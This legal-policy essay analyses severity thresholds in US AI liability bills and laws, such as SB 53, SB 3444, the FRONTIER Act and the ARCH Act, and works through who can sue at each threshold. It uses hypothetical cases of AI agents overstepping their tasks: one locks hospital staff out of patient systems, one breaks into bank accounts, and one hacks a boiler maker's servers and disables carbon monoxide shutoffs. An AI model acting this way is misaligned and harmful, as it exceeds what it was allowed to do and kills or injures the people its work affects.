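# Severity Thresholds in AI Liability Rules: Who Can Sue and What Developers Guard Against

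## What is a severity threshold, and what can it do in a liability rule?

A severity threshold is a stated amount of harm, in money or casualties, at which a legal rule starts, stops or changes. Nuclear law and motor insurance law have used these thresholds for decades, and legislators are now writing them into AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS of laws on the most powerful AI models up to June 2026, reports that all the current US bills set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage. Depending on how the legislature uses the threshold, 100 deaths can allow a victim to sue or bar her from suing.

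Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose AI model. A software firm uses it to build an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The firm sells the agent to a group of hospitals to manage their computer network. When told to remove unused accounts, the agent locks staff out of the patient records and the pharmacy system for nineteen hours. The lockout kills fourteen patients and seriously injures ninety more, and the hospitals lose revenue from cancelled operations. After the systems come back, the hospitals wrongly charge 400,000 former patients $150 each because of a corrupted billing file.

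### How the victims could sue today

The daughter of a man who died that night can sue without an AI statute. Her most obvious claim is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the courts recognise. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

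The daughter has no contract with the company that trained the model, but she does not need one, because the duty of care extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). The paper gives an example close to the hospital case, in which a user asks an agent to make money, the agent breaks into bank accounts to do it, and the developer may be liable for not guarding against that kind of malfunction.

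Proving the breach is harder because the test results and internal warnings that would show carelessness are in the developer's files. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury when a model has behaved outrageously. But searching for that evidence still costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can hope for and may deter some people from suing.

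She might try product liability instead. A commercial seller of a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, and the plaintiff does not have to show that the seller was careless. But it is unclear whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

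The broader idea behind this is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts impose it on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide what qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but add that courts are quite hesitant to lengthen the list.

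Hardly any of the 400,000 people with a false charge on their bill would hire a lawyer over $150. Their usual tool is the class action, in which one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone who says they suffered the same injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) describes it as an exception to the general rule that a lawsuit covers only the people named in it. *Class Action Litigation* (Thomas, 2016) gives claims for small amounts as a standard reason for having class actions.

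Judges made most of the law described so far. A legislature can add to it by writing a new duty into a statute, and it then has to decide who may enforce that duty. If the statute lets injured people sue under it themselves, they have a private right of action. The Belfer Center's *Limiting a Private Right of Action*, written about data privacy, treats the choice between individuals, state attorneys general, federal agencies or some mixture as the one that determines how a law works in practice. When an attorney general sues a developer for civil penalties, the money ordinarily goes to the state, so the daughter would need a claim of her own to recover anything.

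From here on, "ordinary law" means negligence, product liability and the other claims that exist without a special AI statute.

### Four uses of the same number

A legislature could use a threshold of 100 deaths in a statute in four ways. The table shows the daughter's position under each, first in the incident as described and then in a worse version where the outage lasts longer and 114 patients die.

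| Use of the line | With 14 deaths | With 114 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate**: the harm must reach the line before anyone can bring the claim | She cannot bring the claim | She can bring it |
| **Stricter-rule trigger**: above the line the defendant faces a tougher standard | She must prove carelessness | The developer is liable even if it was careful |
| **Shield**: above the line the defendant has protection from liability | She can sue for negligence | She cannot, if the developer met the shield's conditions |
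| **Duty trigger**: the line defines which risks or incidents a developer must plan for, disclose or report | Her claim is the same as before | Her claim is the same as before, but the developer must report the incident and may face a penalty if it does not |

The hundredth death helps her in the first two rows and shuts her out in the third. Her father's death and the evidence of how the developer behaved towards him are the same in both versions, but her rights depend on what happened to strangers in other wards. So she couldn't tell from a news report that a bill "applies to AI disasters that kill 100 people" whether the bill would help or hurt her.

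Current proposals use severity thresholds both to impose liability and to remove it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that an advocacy group offers to state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for harms involving 100 or more deaths. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would relieve a developer of liability for certain harms involving 100 or more deaths or serious injuries if the developer had published and followed its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

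Unlike the others, a duty trigger matters before anyone has been hurt, because its number usually describes a risk. For example, California's SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they manage foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A company under such a rule has to consider a 114-death outage even if one never happens. The rule can also affect lawsuits indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that sort of harm.

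### Whether ordinary law survives beside the line

The effect of a gate depends on whether the statute also has a savings clause, which leaves existing legal claims in force. If it does, a gate at 100 deaths blocks only the new claim the statute creates, and with 14 deaths the daughter can still sue for negligence exactly as she could before. If it doesn't, whether she can sue depends on how a court interprets the legislature's silence. The Congressional Research Service explains that a federal statute can displace state tort law entirely or leave parts of it intact, depending on the drafting.

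The same provision can look like a gate or like a trigger for a stricter rule, depending on how much of the statute one reads. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, only a person who has suffered catastrophic harm may bring the new claim, which looks like a gate when read alone. But a later section preserves negligence, product liability and every other existing claim, so in practice the threshold marks the point where a tougher standard becomes available.

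A severity threshold that works as a shield has to displace some ordinary law above the threshold, or it would protect nobody. The family of a single victim needs to know whether the shield also changes the law for smaller harm. The Illinois bill has no savings clause to preserve existing claims, but its protection covers only the large harms it defines, so the family's claims would seem to be unaffected.

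### What goes into the count

The incident killed 14 people and seriously injured 90. It would fall far short of a threshold of 100 deaths. The Illinois bill sets its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries combined, so the incident would exceed it, with 104. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets separate thresholds of 100 deaths or 500 people with substantial injury or illness, and the incident would meet neither. That bill also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no numerical threshold, so a hospital outage might qualify on that ground even if no one died.

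Legislators have to decide what kinds and amounts of harm a statute applies to, which together are its covered harm. Covered harm usually includes bodily harm and property damage. It is unclear whether it includes money lost without any physical damage, such as the hospitals' revenue from cancelled operations, because that may not count as property damage. California's statute includes intangible property but excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. None of these three texts lists emotional distress. The European Union's rules are much broader. CSIS notes that a serious incident under them can be the death of one person or a violation of fundamental rights.

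An aggregation rule specifies which losses are added together. Suppose the agent fails in four different hospital groups between March and September, and 30 patients die each time. California's threshold refers to "a single incident", so these count as four events of 30 deaths, and none comes near 100. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, as summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), losses count per event or over any 12-month period, so the total is 120 and the fourth failure takes it past 100.

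Under a twelve-month rule, the legal position of the families from March could change half a year after the death. A stricter-rule trigger would give them an easier claim in September, while a shield with the same window could, read literally, take a claim away. A single-incident rule avoids this, but courts would have to decide what counts as one incident. If all four groups installed the same faulty update on the same evening, their lawyers would argue for one event or four, depending on which helped them.

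### Lines drawn by the size of the developer

The same statutes also contain size thresholds, which readers often confuse with severity thresholds. Size thresholds measure the model or the company and determine who is regulated. The usual one is 10^26 computational operations used to train a model. The Illinois bill has an alternative test of $100 million in computing cost, and California imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws call the companies above such thresholds frontier developers.

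A company can work out before it starts training whether it will be above a size threshold, but no one can know whether an accident will pass a harm threshold until it has happened, and sometimes not until long afterwards. Under the three American rules, the harm threshold matters only if the developer has also passed the size threshold. If the hospital agent had run on a model from a small developer that had never come near the size thresholds, none of the three rules would have applied, despite the 114 deaths, and the families would have had to rely on ordinary law for the same losses.

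### Harm below the line and harm spread thin

The 14 deaths are sub-threshold harm, which may be grave for its victims but totals less than the threshold. The false charges are diffuse harm, which is small for each person but can be large in total, here $60 million. Both tend to be overlooked in laws written for catastrophes, for quite different reasons. The daughter's claim is large enough for a lawyer to take on its own, so she only needs the statute to preserve that claim or let her sue under its own terms.

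A person who has lost $150 gains little from permission to sue unless they can join a class action or a public official is willing to bring the case. Courts also hear negligence claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan describes a "remedial black hole" in which a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer and nobody is liable in negligence. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved, as in Van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a person whose bank login a thief steals with an AI system's help. They add that some harms, such as damage to an election, are hard to count as any person's injury or property loss.

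Diffuse harm can exceed a threshold. If the billing fault had spread to hospitals across the country and reached 8 million patients, the total would be $1.2 billion. That would exceed a $1 billion property threshold if a court counted the money as lost property and the aggregation rule combined all the charges. Each patient would still have lost $150, and would have no more reason than before to hire a lawyer alone.

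## Where do AI laws and bills draw the line?

The $1.2 billion billing fault exceeds the dollar threshold in every current U.S. law and bill, but it would probably not count under most of them. California's SB 53, whose definitions are on the legal research site Counsel Stack, covers a loss only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A corrupted billing file is not theft, because nobody meant to take the money. Even the 114-death outage might fall outside the definition, unless a court treated the lockout as a cyberattack or as an escape from the user's control.

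The number is only part of each threshold. The table shows the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. SB 3444 is the Illinois shield bill from the previous section, and the ARCH Act is the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

| Text and status | Use of the line | Harm that meets it | Who enforces | Effect on other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (governor vetoed it, September 2024) | Duty trigger | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Attorney general | Leaves it in force |
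| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Duty trigger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Attorney general | Leaves state law in force, overrides local rules on frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Duty trigger | California's definition, after amendment | Attorney general | Creates no private right of action |
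| Illinois SB 315 (applies in stages from January 2027) | Duty trigger | Closely modelled on California's definition | Attorney general alone | Creates no private right of action |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (House bill, no floor vote by mid-September 2026) | Duty trigger for developers, shield for auditors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Overrides state disclosure, audit and incident rules for developers |
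| Illinois SB 3444 (in committee, April 2026) | Shield | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, over no stated period | Nobody; the developer raises it as a defence | Removes claims above the line |
| ARCH Act (model bill, July 2026) | Stricter-rule trigger | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or $1 billion in property damage within twelve months, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Victims and the attorney general | Leaves it in force |

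None of these texts uses its number as a pure gate, although SB 1047 was easy to read as one.

### What the attorney general could have sued over under SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before using or releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and the bill banned release if that risk was unreasonable. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity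 counted too. For cyberattacks, losses from several related incidents were added together. The definition didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

The dispute was over how severe the harm had to be before the attorney general could sue. The June version allowed injunctions, damages for the people harmed and an order to shut the model down, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If "harm" meant critical harm, the state would have had to wait for a catastrophe or the imminent threat of one, and the $500 million figure would have limited when it could sue. If it meant any harm, the figure only described the risks a company had to guard against, and a single death resulting from a violation would have been enough.

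I think the broader reading was right. The bill the legislature passed that August allowed penalties for a violation that caused death, bodily harm or damage to property, with no minimum amount. The point mattered because the June version set large penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model (excluding labour) for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also preserved every right and remedy under existing law, so neither reading would have taken a claim away from a victim.

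Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted

The replacement, SB 53, requires much less. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it relies on transparency and sets no standard for the quality of a developer's published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage threshold for a catastrophe.

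SB 53 also excludes some losses even when the total meets its threshold. Besides falls in share value, it does not count harm from information available elsewhere in substantially the same form, from lawful federal government activity, or from software in which the model played no material part. The committee's analysis lists all but the last of these among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

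New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Illinois had two frontier AI bills in 2026 that are easy to confuse. Governor JB Pritzker signed one of them, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, into law on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit every year. SB 315 does not shield anyone from liability for mass deaths. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business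 and Human Rights, 2026) summarises the law's catastrophic risks as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from the developer's control, the same three routes California uses.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and, in practice, a national standard, since developers will run the same models everywhere.

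### The federal bill, and a shield for auditors

The FRONTIER Act would turn that standard into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Scott Franklin (R-Florida) proposed it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) was among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

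The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same exclusions and the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons listed and replaces California's test of whether help is "expert-level" with a test of whether the help is publicly available. Violating the disclosure and reporting duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that ignored the rules for a year could owe $365 million.

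The bill uses this number in two other provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill gives that body immunity from suits over losses resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in a model it assessed.

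This immunity applies only at or above the threshold that triggers the developer's duties. If a licensed auditor carelessly approved a model that then killed 60 people in a cyberattack, the families could not sue the auditor for negligence. They would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than usual in civil cases, and they could not demand the auditor's documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss. Someone who had lost only property could not sue the auditor at all.

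I am not sure where the line for auditors falls. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties. Suppose that risk was real, but the attack killed only 30 people because the network went down early. An auditor would argue that the risk had materialised anyway, while the families would say that 30 deaths is not a catastrophe under the bill's definition. The wording seems to me to allow both readings.

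The bill leaves general law unchanged for everyone except auditors. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, which covers most of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois do. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive. It is less clear whether states could pass their own version of the ARCH Act. Such a law would target AI developers, but liability for harm is not among the three subjects that the bill reserves for the federal government.

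Congress has not acted yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

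### The Illinois bill that would have limited liability

SB 3444 shields a developer that was careless but not reckless, provided it published and followed its safety plans. The bill covers harm that involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that a model causes without meaningful human intervention through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. That conduct can be a crime of negligence, so this second category is broader than California's.

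The conditions are easy to meet. The Illinois General Assembly text requires a "high-level summary" of testing, risk thresholds and mitigations, and lets the developer decide what those are. The developer must have adhered to the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, a company that tested carefully, released its model and then carelessly ignored months of warnings would still have met that condition, though it would lose the liability shield if a court found this reckless. A developer can also skip publication when it foresees no material difference from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that has produced such a protocol can satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

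Unlike SB 53 and the ARCH Act, the bill has no rule on whether to add together harm from separate events. It refers only to harm that "a frontier model" caused or materially enabled. A court might read this to mean harm from a single event. Otherwise, deaths would add up over the model's whole life, and a developer whose model had caused 90 deaths in a series of attacks would be closer to qualifying for the bill's protection than one whose model had caused ten.

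OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, arguing that such rules focus on the most serious harms without keeping the technology from people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should come with accountability and should not excuse companies from liability. Critics outside the companies also objected to the immunity. I find the critics more persuasive. Immunity can be fair if developers must take real precautions in return, but under this bill they can qualify with whatever precautions they choose to write down.

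The bill seems to have stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to a subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18 and twice set a committee deadline, the later one April 24. The legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June. Even if SB 3444 had passed, it would have stopped applying as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly impose such requirements.

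### The model bill that would increase liability

The ARCH Act is the only text in the table that lets victims sue under it. It declares developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and imposes strict liability on that basis. Victims could sue alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm is disruption of critical infrastructure.

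The bill has no list like California's of the ways harm must occur to count. It covers harm caused by an AI model, whether through a weapon, a bad diagnosis or a software update. But it does not add the categories of harm together, so a developer whose models caused 99 deaths and 499 injuries in a year would be below both casualty thresholds. The same events would be far above California's threshold.

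The number also helps define which models the bill covers. The Future of Life Institute text defines a frontier AI model partly by its ability to cause harm of the magnitude the bill calls catastrophic. A family suing over 100 deaths should have no trouble showing that the model meets that part of the definition, since the deaths are good evidence of the ability.

Developers often use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that build on their models, so the ARCH Act would void clauses that make another company cover the developer's losses. It would also override terms of service that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can recover. Companies that only use or resell a model would be exempt from the new strict liability, though existing law would still apply to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance if one released it and another trained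 it further, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others.

### How 50, 100 and $1 billion spread

SB 1047 set a damage threshold of $500 million and no casualty number. In 2025 California and New York both set the damage threshold at $1 billion, but California set its casualty threshold at 50 and New York at 100. California's law took effect first, and New York lowered its number to 50 when it aligned its text with California's. Illinois followed the same model, and then Congress took it up. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, says that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would elevate leading state transparency, auditing and whistleblower laws to nationwide standards. The FRONTIER Act followed that draft a few weeks later and used California's numbers. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe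 as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the draft bill Anthropic published in October 2026 also uses 50 casualties and $1 billion.

Illinois's SB 3444 repeats almost word for word the original definition of critical harm that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Both include the thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a billion dollars in damage, and the test of whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it. New York's legislators wrote the definition to describe harm that developers should prevent, but the Illinois bill uses it to describe harm that developers would not have to pay for.

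Legislators mostly explained why the threshold is high, and said little about why they set it at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The 2024 committee analysis defended SB 1047 as a bill that would block models only in "extreme cases", so the threshold served partly to reassure people that the bill was modest. In 2025 the committee listed the changes to SB 53 since its last vote on the bill: the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the audit requirement had been removed. The list doesn't include the casualty and damage figures. Companies and legislators seem to have bargained hard over who the law covers and what a violation costs, and much less over what counts as a catastrophe.

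The ARCH Act treats large harm differently because, according to its findings, frontier AI can cause harm on a scale that no individual victim or downstream business "can absorb or insure against". That is a decent argument for a threshold, but not for setting it at $1 billion, because a $50 million loss would ruin most small hospitals.

Sponsors of the later bills had a more practical reason to copy. They wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Governor Pritzker presented SB 315 as a step towards a national framework built by the states, because Congress had not acted, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). I think this is a good reason to copy a duty trigger, because a developer can then write one safety plan for the whole country. It matters fairly little whether the plan starts at 50 deaths or at 80, since the precautions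 would be much the same. Avoiding a patchwork is a weak reason to copy a shield or a stricter-rule trigger, where the exact number decides whether a particular family gets paid.

The numbers in the severity threshold are also hard to change. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its computing and revenue thresholds and would require a review of them every two years. Each year, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Neither provision covers the severity threshold, so inflation will slowly lower the real value of its $1 billion figure unless legislators amend it.

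### Bills with no minimum amount of harm

Other bills would let people sue over AI however many others were hurt. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced on September 29, 2025, by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal product liability claim against companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers "harm to business or consumer" and sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar losses. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability as possible claims against developers. Individuals and state attorneys general could both sue.

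A company that deploys an AI system would be liable under the bill if it modified or misused the system without authority, but it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* explains that foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as a safety net of minimal protection.

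The Future of Life Institute published a companion to the ARCH Act, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), in the same month. The companion would settle whether frontier AI models are products by declaring that they are, with their developers as the manufacturers. It would also give courts factors for deciding whether a model is defective, such as its human control mechanisms and its testing before release.

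The model bill summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) covers only AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs don't have to show a minimum level of harm to sue over a covered model. The summary gives a child's suicide as an example of the harm the bill is meant to address. If a state passed both model bills, a family could sue over one death by proving a defect, and after 100 deaths it would no longer need to prove a defect.

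Two proposals from October 2026 base liability on what the AI system did. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Six days later, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause.

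*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's liability draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help someone like the daughter in the hospital example. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Trahan also cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, which sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties for safety duties, but press summaries of her liability draft mention no minimum.

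## Who can sue on each side of the line?

The hospital outage is a poor test of the casualty thresholds because a court might treat it as disruption of critical infrastructure, for which the ARCH Act sets no minimum number of casualties. A better test is an accident that causes deaths without disrupting critical infrastructure. In this example, a firm that services home boilers runs an agent built on a frontier model and tells it to reduce false alarms. The agent breaks into the boiler manufacturer's servers and turns off the carbon monoxide shutoff in thousands of homes.

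In this example, each person who dies leaves a separate family, everyone else recovers fully, and there is little property damage. The model's developer exceeds every size threshold. It published and followed its safety plans, and it was careless but not reckless in testing the model. Because the agent broke into a computer system unsupervised, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 3444 both cover this kind of harm if enough people die.

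The table shows what claims the families would have against the developer under ordinary state law alone, and under ordinary state law plus one of three texts. Of the three, only SB 53 is in force.

| Deaths | Ordinary law alone | With SB 53 | With SB 3444 | With the ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The family can sue if it proves carelessness | Same | Same | Same |
| 40 | All 40 families can sue on those terms | Same | Same | Same |
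| 99 | All 99 can | Same | Same | Same |
| 100 | All 100 can | Same | None has a claim | All 100 can sue without proving carelessness |
| 300 | All 300 can | Same | None has a claim | All 300 can sue without proving carelessness |

### Where the number of deaths makes no difference

Under ordinary law, the fortieth family needs the same evidence of carelessness and causation as the first. In California, the developer couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own, because a state statute bars that defence, as Ramakrishnan notes. A neighbour who found the bodies or a landlord whose tenants moved out would usually have no claim, however large the disaster, because they suffered only emotional or financial loss, which negligence law seldom covers.

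SB 53 gives none of these people a new claim. Its threshold is more than 50 casualties, so 99 deaths would be a catastrophe under the statute and 40 would not, but the families would have the same rights in both cases. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer broke its duties to publish and report. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or about $3,300 per death if 300 people died, and the families would receive none of it.

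A family could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness. But if the family had lost one person, the defendant might argue that the legislature meant to prevent harm to more than 50 people. If a court agreed, that threshold would weaken the family's case, even though SB 53 does not use it to decide who can sue.

### What changes at the hundredth death

Under Illinois's SB 3444, victims' families would have a claim against the developer if 99 people died, but not if 100 did. In the second case, they could still have a claim if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it failed to meet the bill's publication conditions. Recklessness means roughly that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The bill makes the absence of recklessness a condition of the developer's liability shield, so a court might require the developer to prove it, but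 the bill doesn't assign the burden of proof.

The families could also sue the boiler firm, since the bill protects only companies that have trained a frontier model. But a regional boiler firm could not pay damages for 100 deaths, which would make it what lawyers call judgment-proof.

Under the ARCH Act, if a developer's models caused 100 deaths within twelve months, none of the 100 families would have to prove carelessness. Each would still have to prove that a frontier model caused its own loss and that the same developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths in that period.

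The ARCH Act would arguably help smaller groups too. The Future of Life Institute text declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law", and that sentence contains no threshold. Judges already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, so the family of a single victim could ask for it under ordinary law, which the bill preserves.

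A developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose is strict liability for catastrophic harms, and that the next subsection, which imposes liability for exactly those harms, would be largely pointless if one death were enough. The family could answer that the subsection would still matter, because victims of catastrophic harm could also ignore arbitration clauses and recover the whole loss from any one of several developers. The developer probably has the better argument, because courts generally limit strict liability to the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, and the bill's findings are about large-scale harm. But if the family won, the figure of 100 would matter only for these extra rights.

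### Whose harm is "catastrophic harm"?

The ARCH Act lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but it defines catastrophic harm as something that happens to a group, such as 100 deaths. Under a literal reading, no individual could suffer catastrophic harm, so no one could use the private right of action. A court would almost certainly reject this reading, because the same sentence allows people to sue individually and the bill is meant to give victims a remedy.

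A narrower reading would limit the claim to people whose own losses make up the total that meets the threshold. If the gas killed 100 people and left 30 others with brain damage, the families of the dead could use the easier standard. The 30 survivors would have to prove carelessness, because the threshold for injuries is 500.

The wording fits a broader reading better. It describes harm "that results in" the deaths, so the harm can be the poisoning itself, which the survivors also suffered. This reading works well for a single event but badly with the twelve-month rule, under which the total can come from the cumulative operation of all the developer's models. Someone injured by a warehouse robot in June could then claim strict liability because 100 people had died from carbon monoxide earlier that year. A court might accept the broad reading only for single events, but nothing in the text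 makes that distinction.

SB 3444 has the same flaw. It protects developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A family could argue that it is suing over one death, which is not a critical harm. Under that reading, the shield would block almost no lawsuits, so a court would probably reject it for the same reason it would reject the literal reading of the ARCH Act.

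### When the hundredth death comes late

Suppose that instead of all happening in one night, the deaths happen one or two at a time over eleven months, as more firms install the agent. Coroners blame most of them on old boilers. The family of a man who died in January can't know whether he is one of three victims or three hundred.

The family could wait, but many states give relatives only two years to bring a wrongful death claim. Suing for negligence at once is safer, and since courts usually let plaintiffs amend a pending case, the family could add the ARCH Act claim if the total reaches 100 while the case is open. The bill's own deadline is six years from when the family discovered the injury, or should have. The deaths that count toward the total all fall within twelve months, so if the total comes to light in the fourth year, every family should still be in time.

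The problem is cases that have already ended. Suppose that in the fourth year a public health agency reviews old carbon monoxide deaths and finds the hundredth, after some families have settled. In return for payment, those families will normally have signed a release of all claims arising from the death, including ones they didn't know about.

The one argument left to these families would be that a settlement is a contract, and the ARCH Act's remedies override "any contrary provision in a contract". A developer would answer that the clause's examples, such as arbitration requirements and limits on liability, are terms that companies impose before anyone is hurt. It could add that if the clause cancelled releases, no developer could settle a claim under the bill. The developer's reading seems more likely to win.

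A family that lost at trial would be in a worse position. A final judgment generally prevents the same plaintiff from suing the same defendant again over the same events, even on a new legal theory. The family would have to persuade the court to make an exception on the ground that the strict liability claim did not exist when it first sued. Even with an exception, a jury's finding that the developer had been careful would not affect the strict liability claim, but a finding that the agent hadn't caused the death would probably leave the family with no claim.

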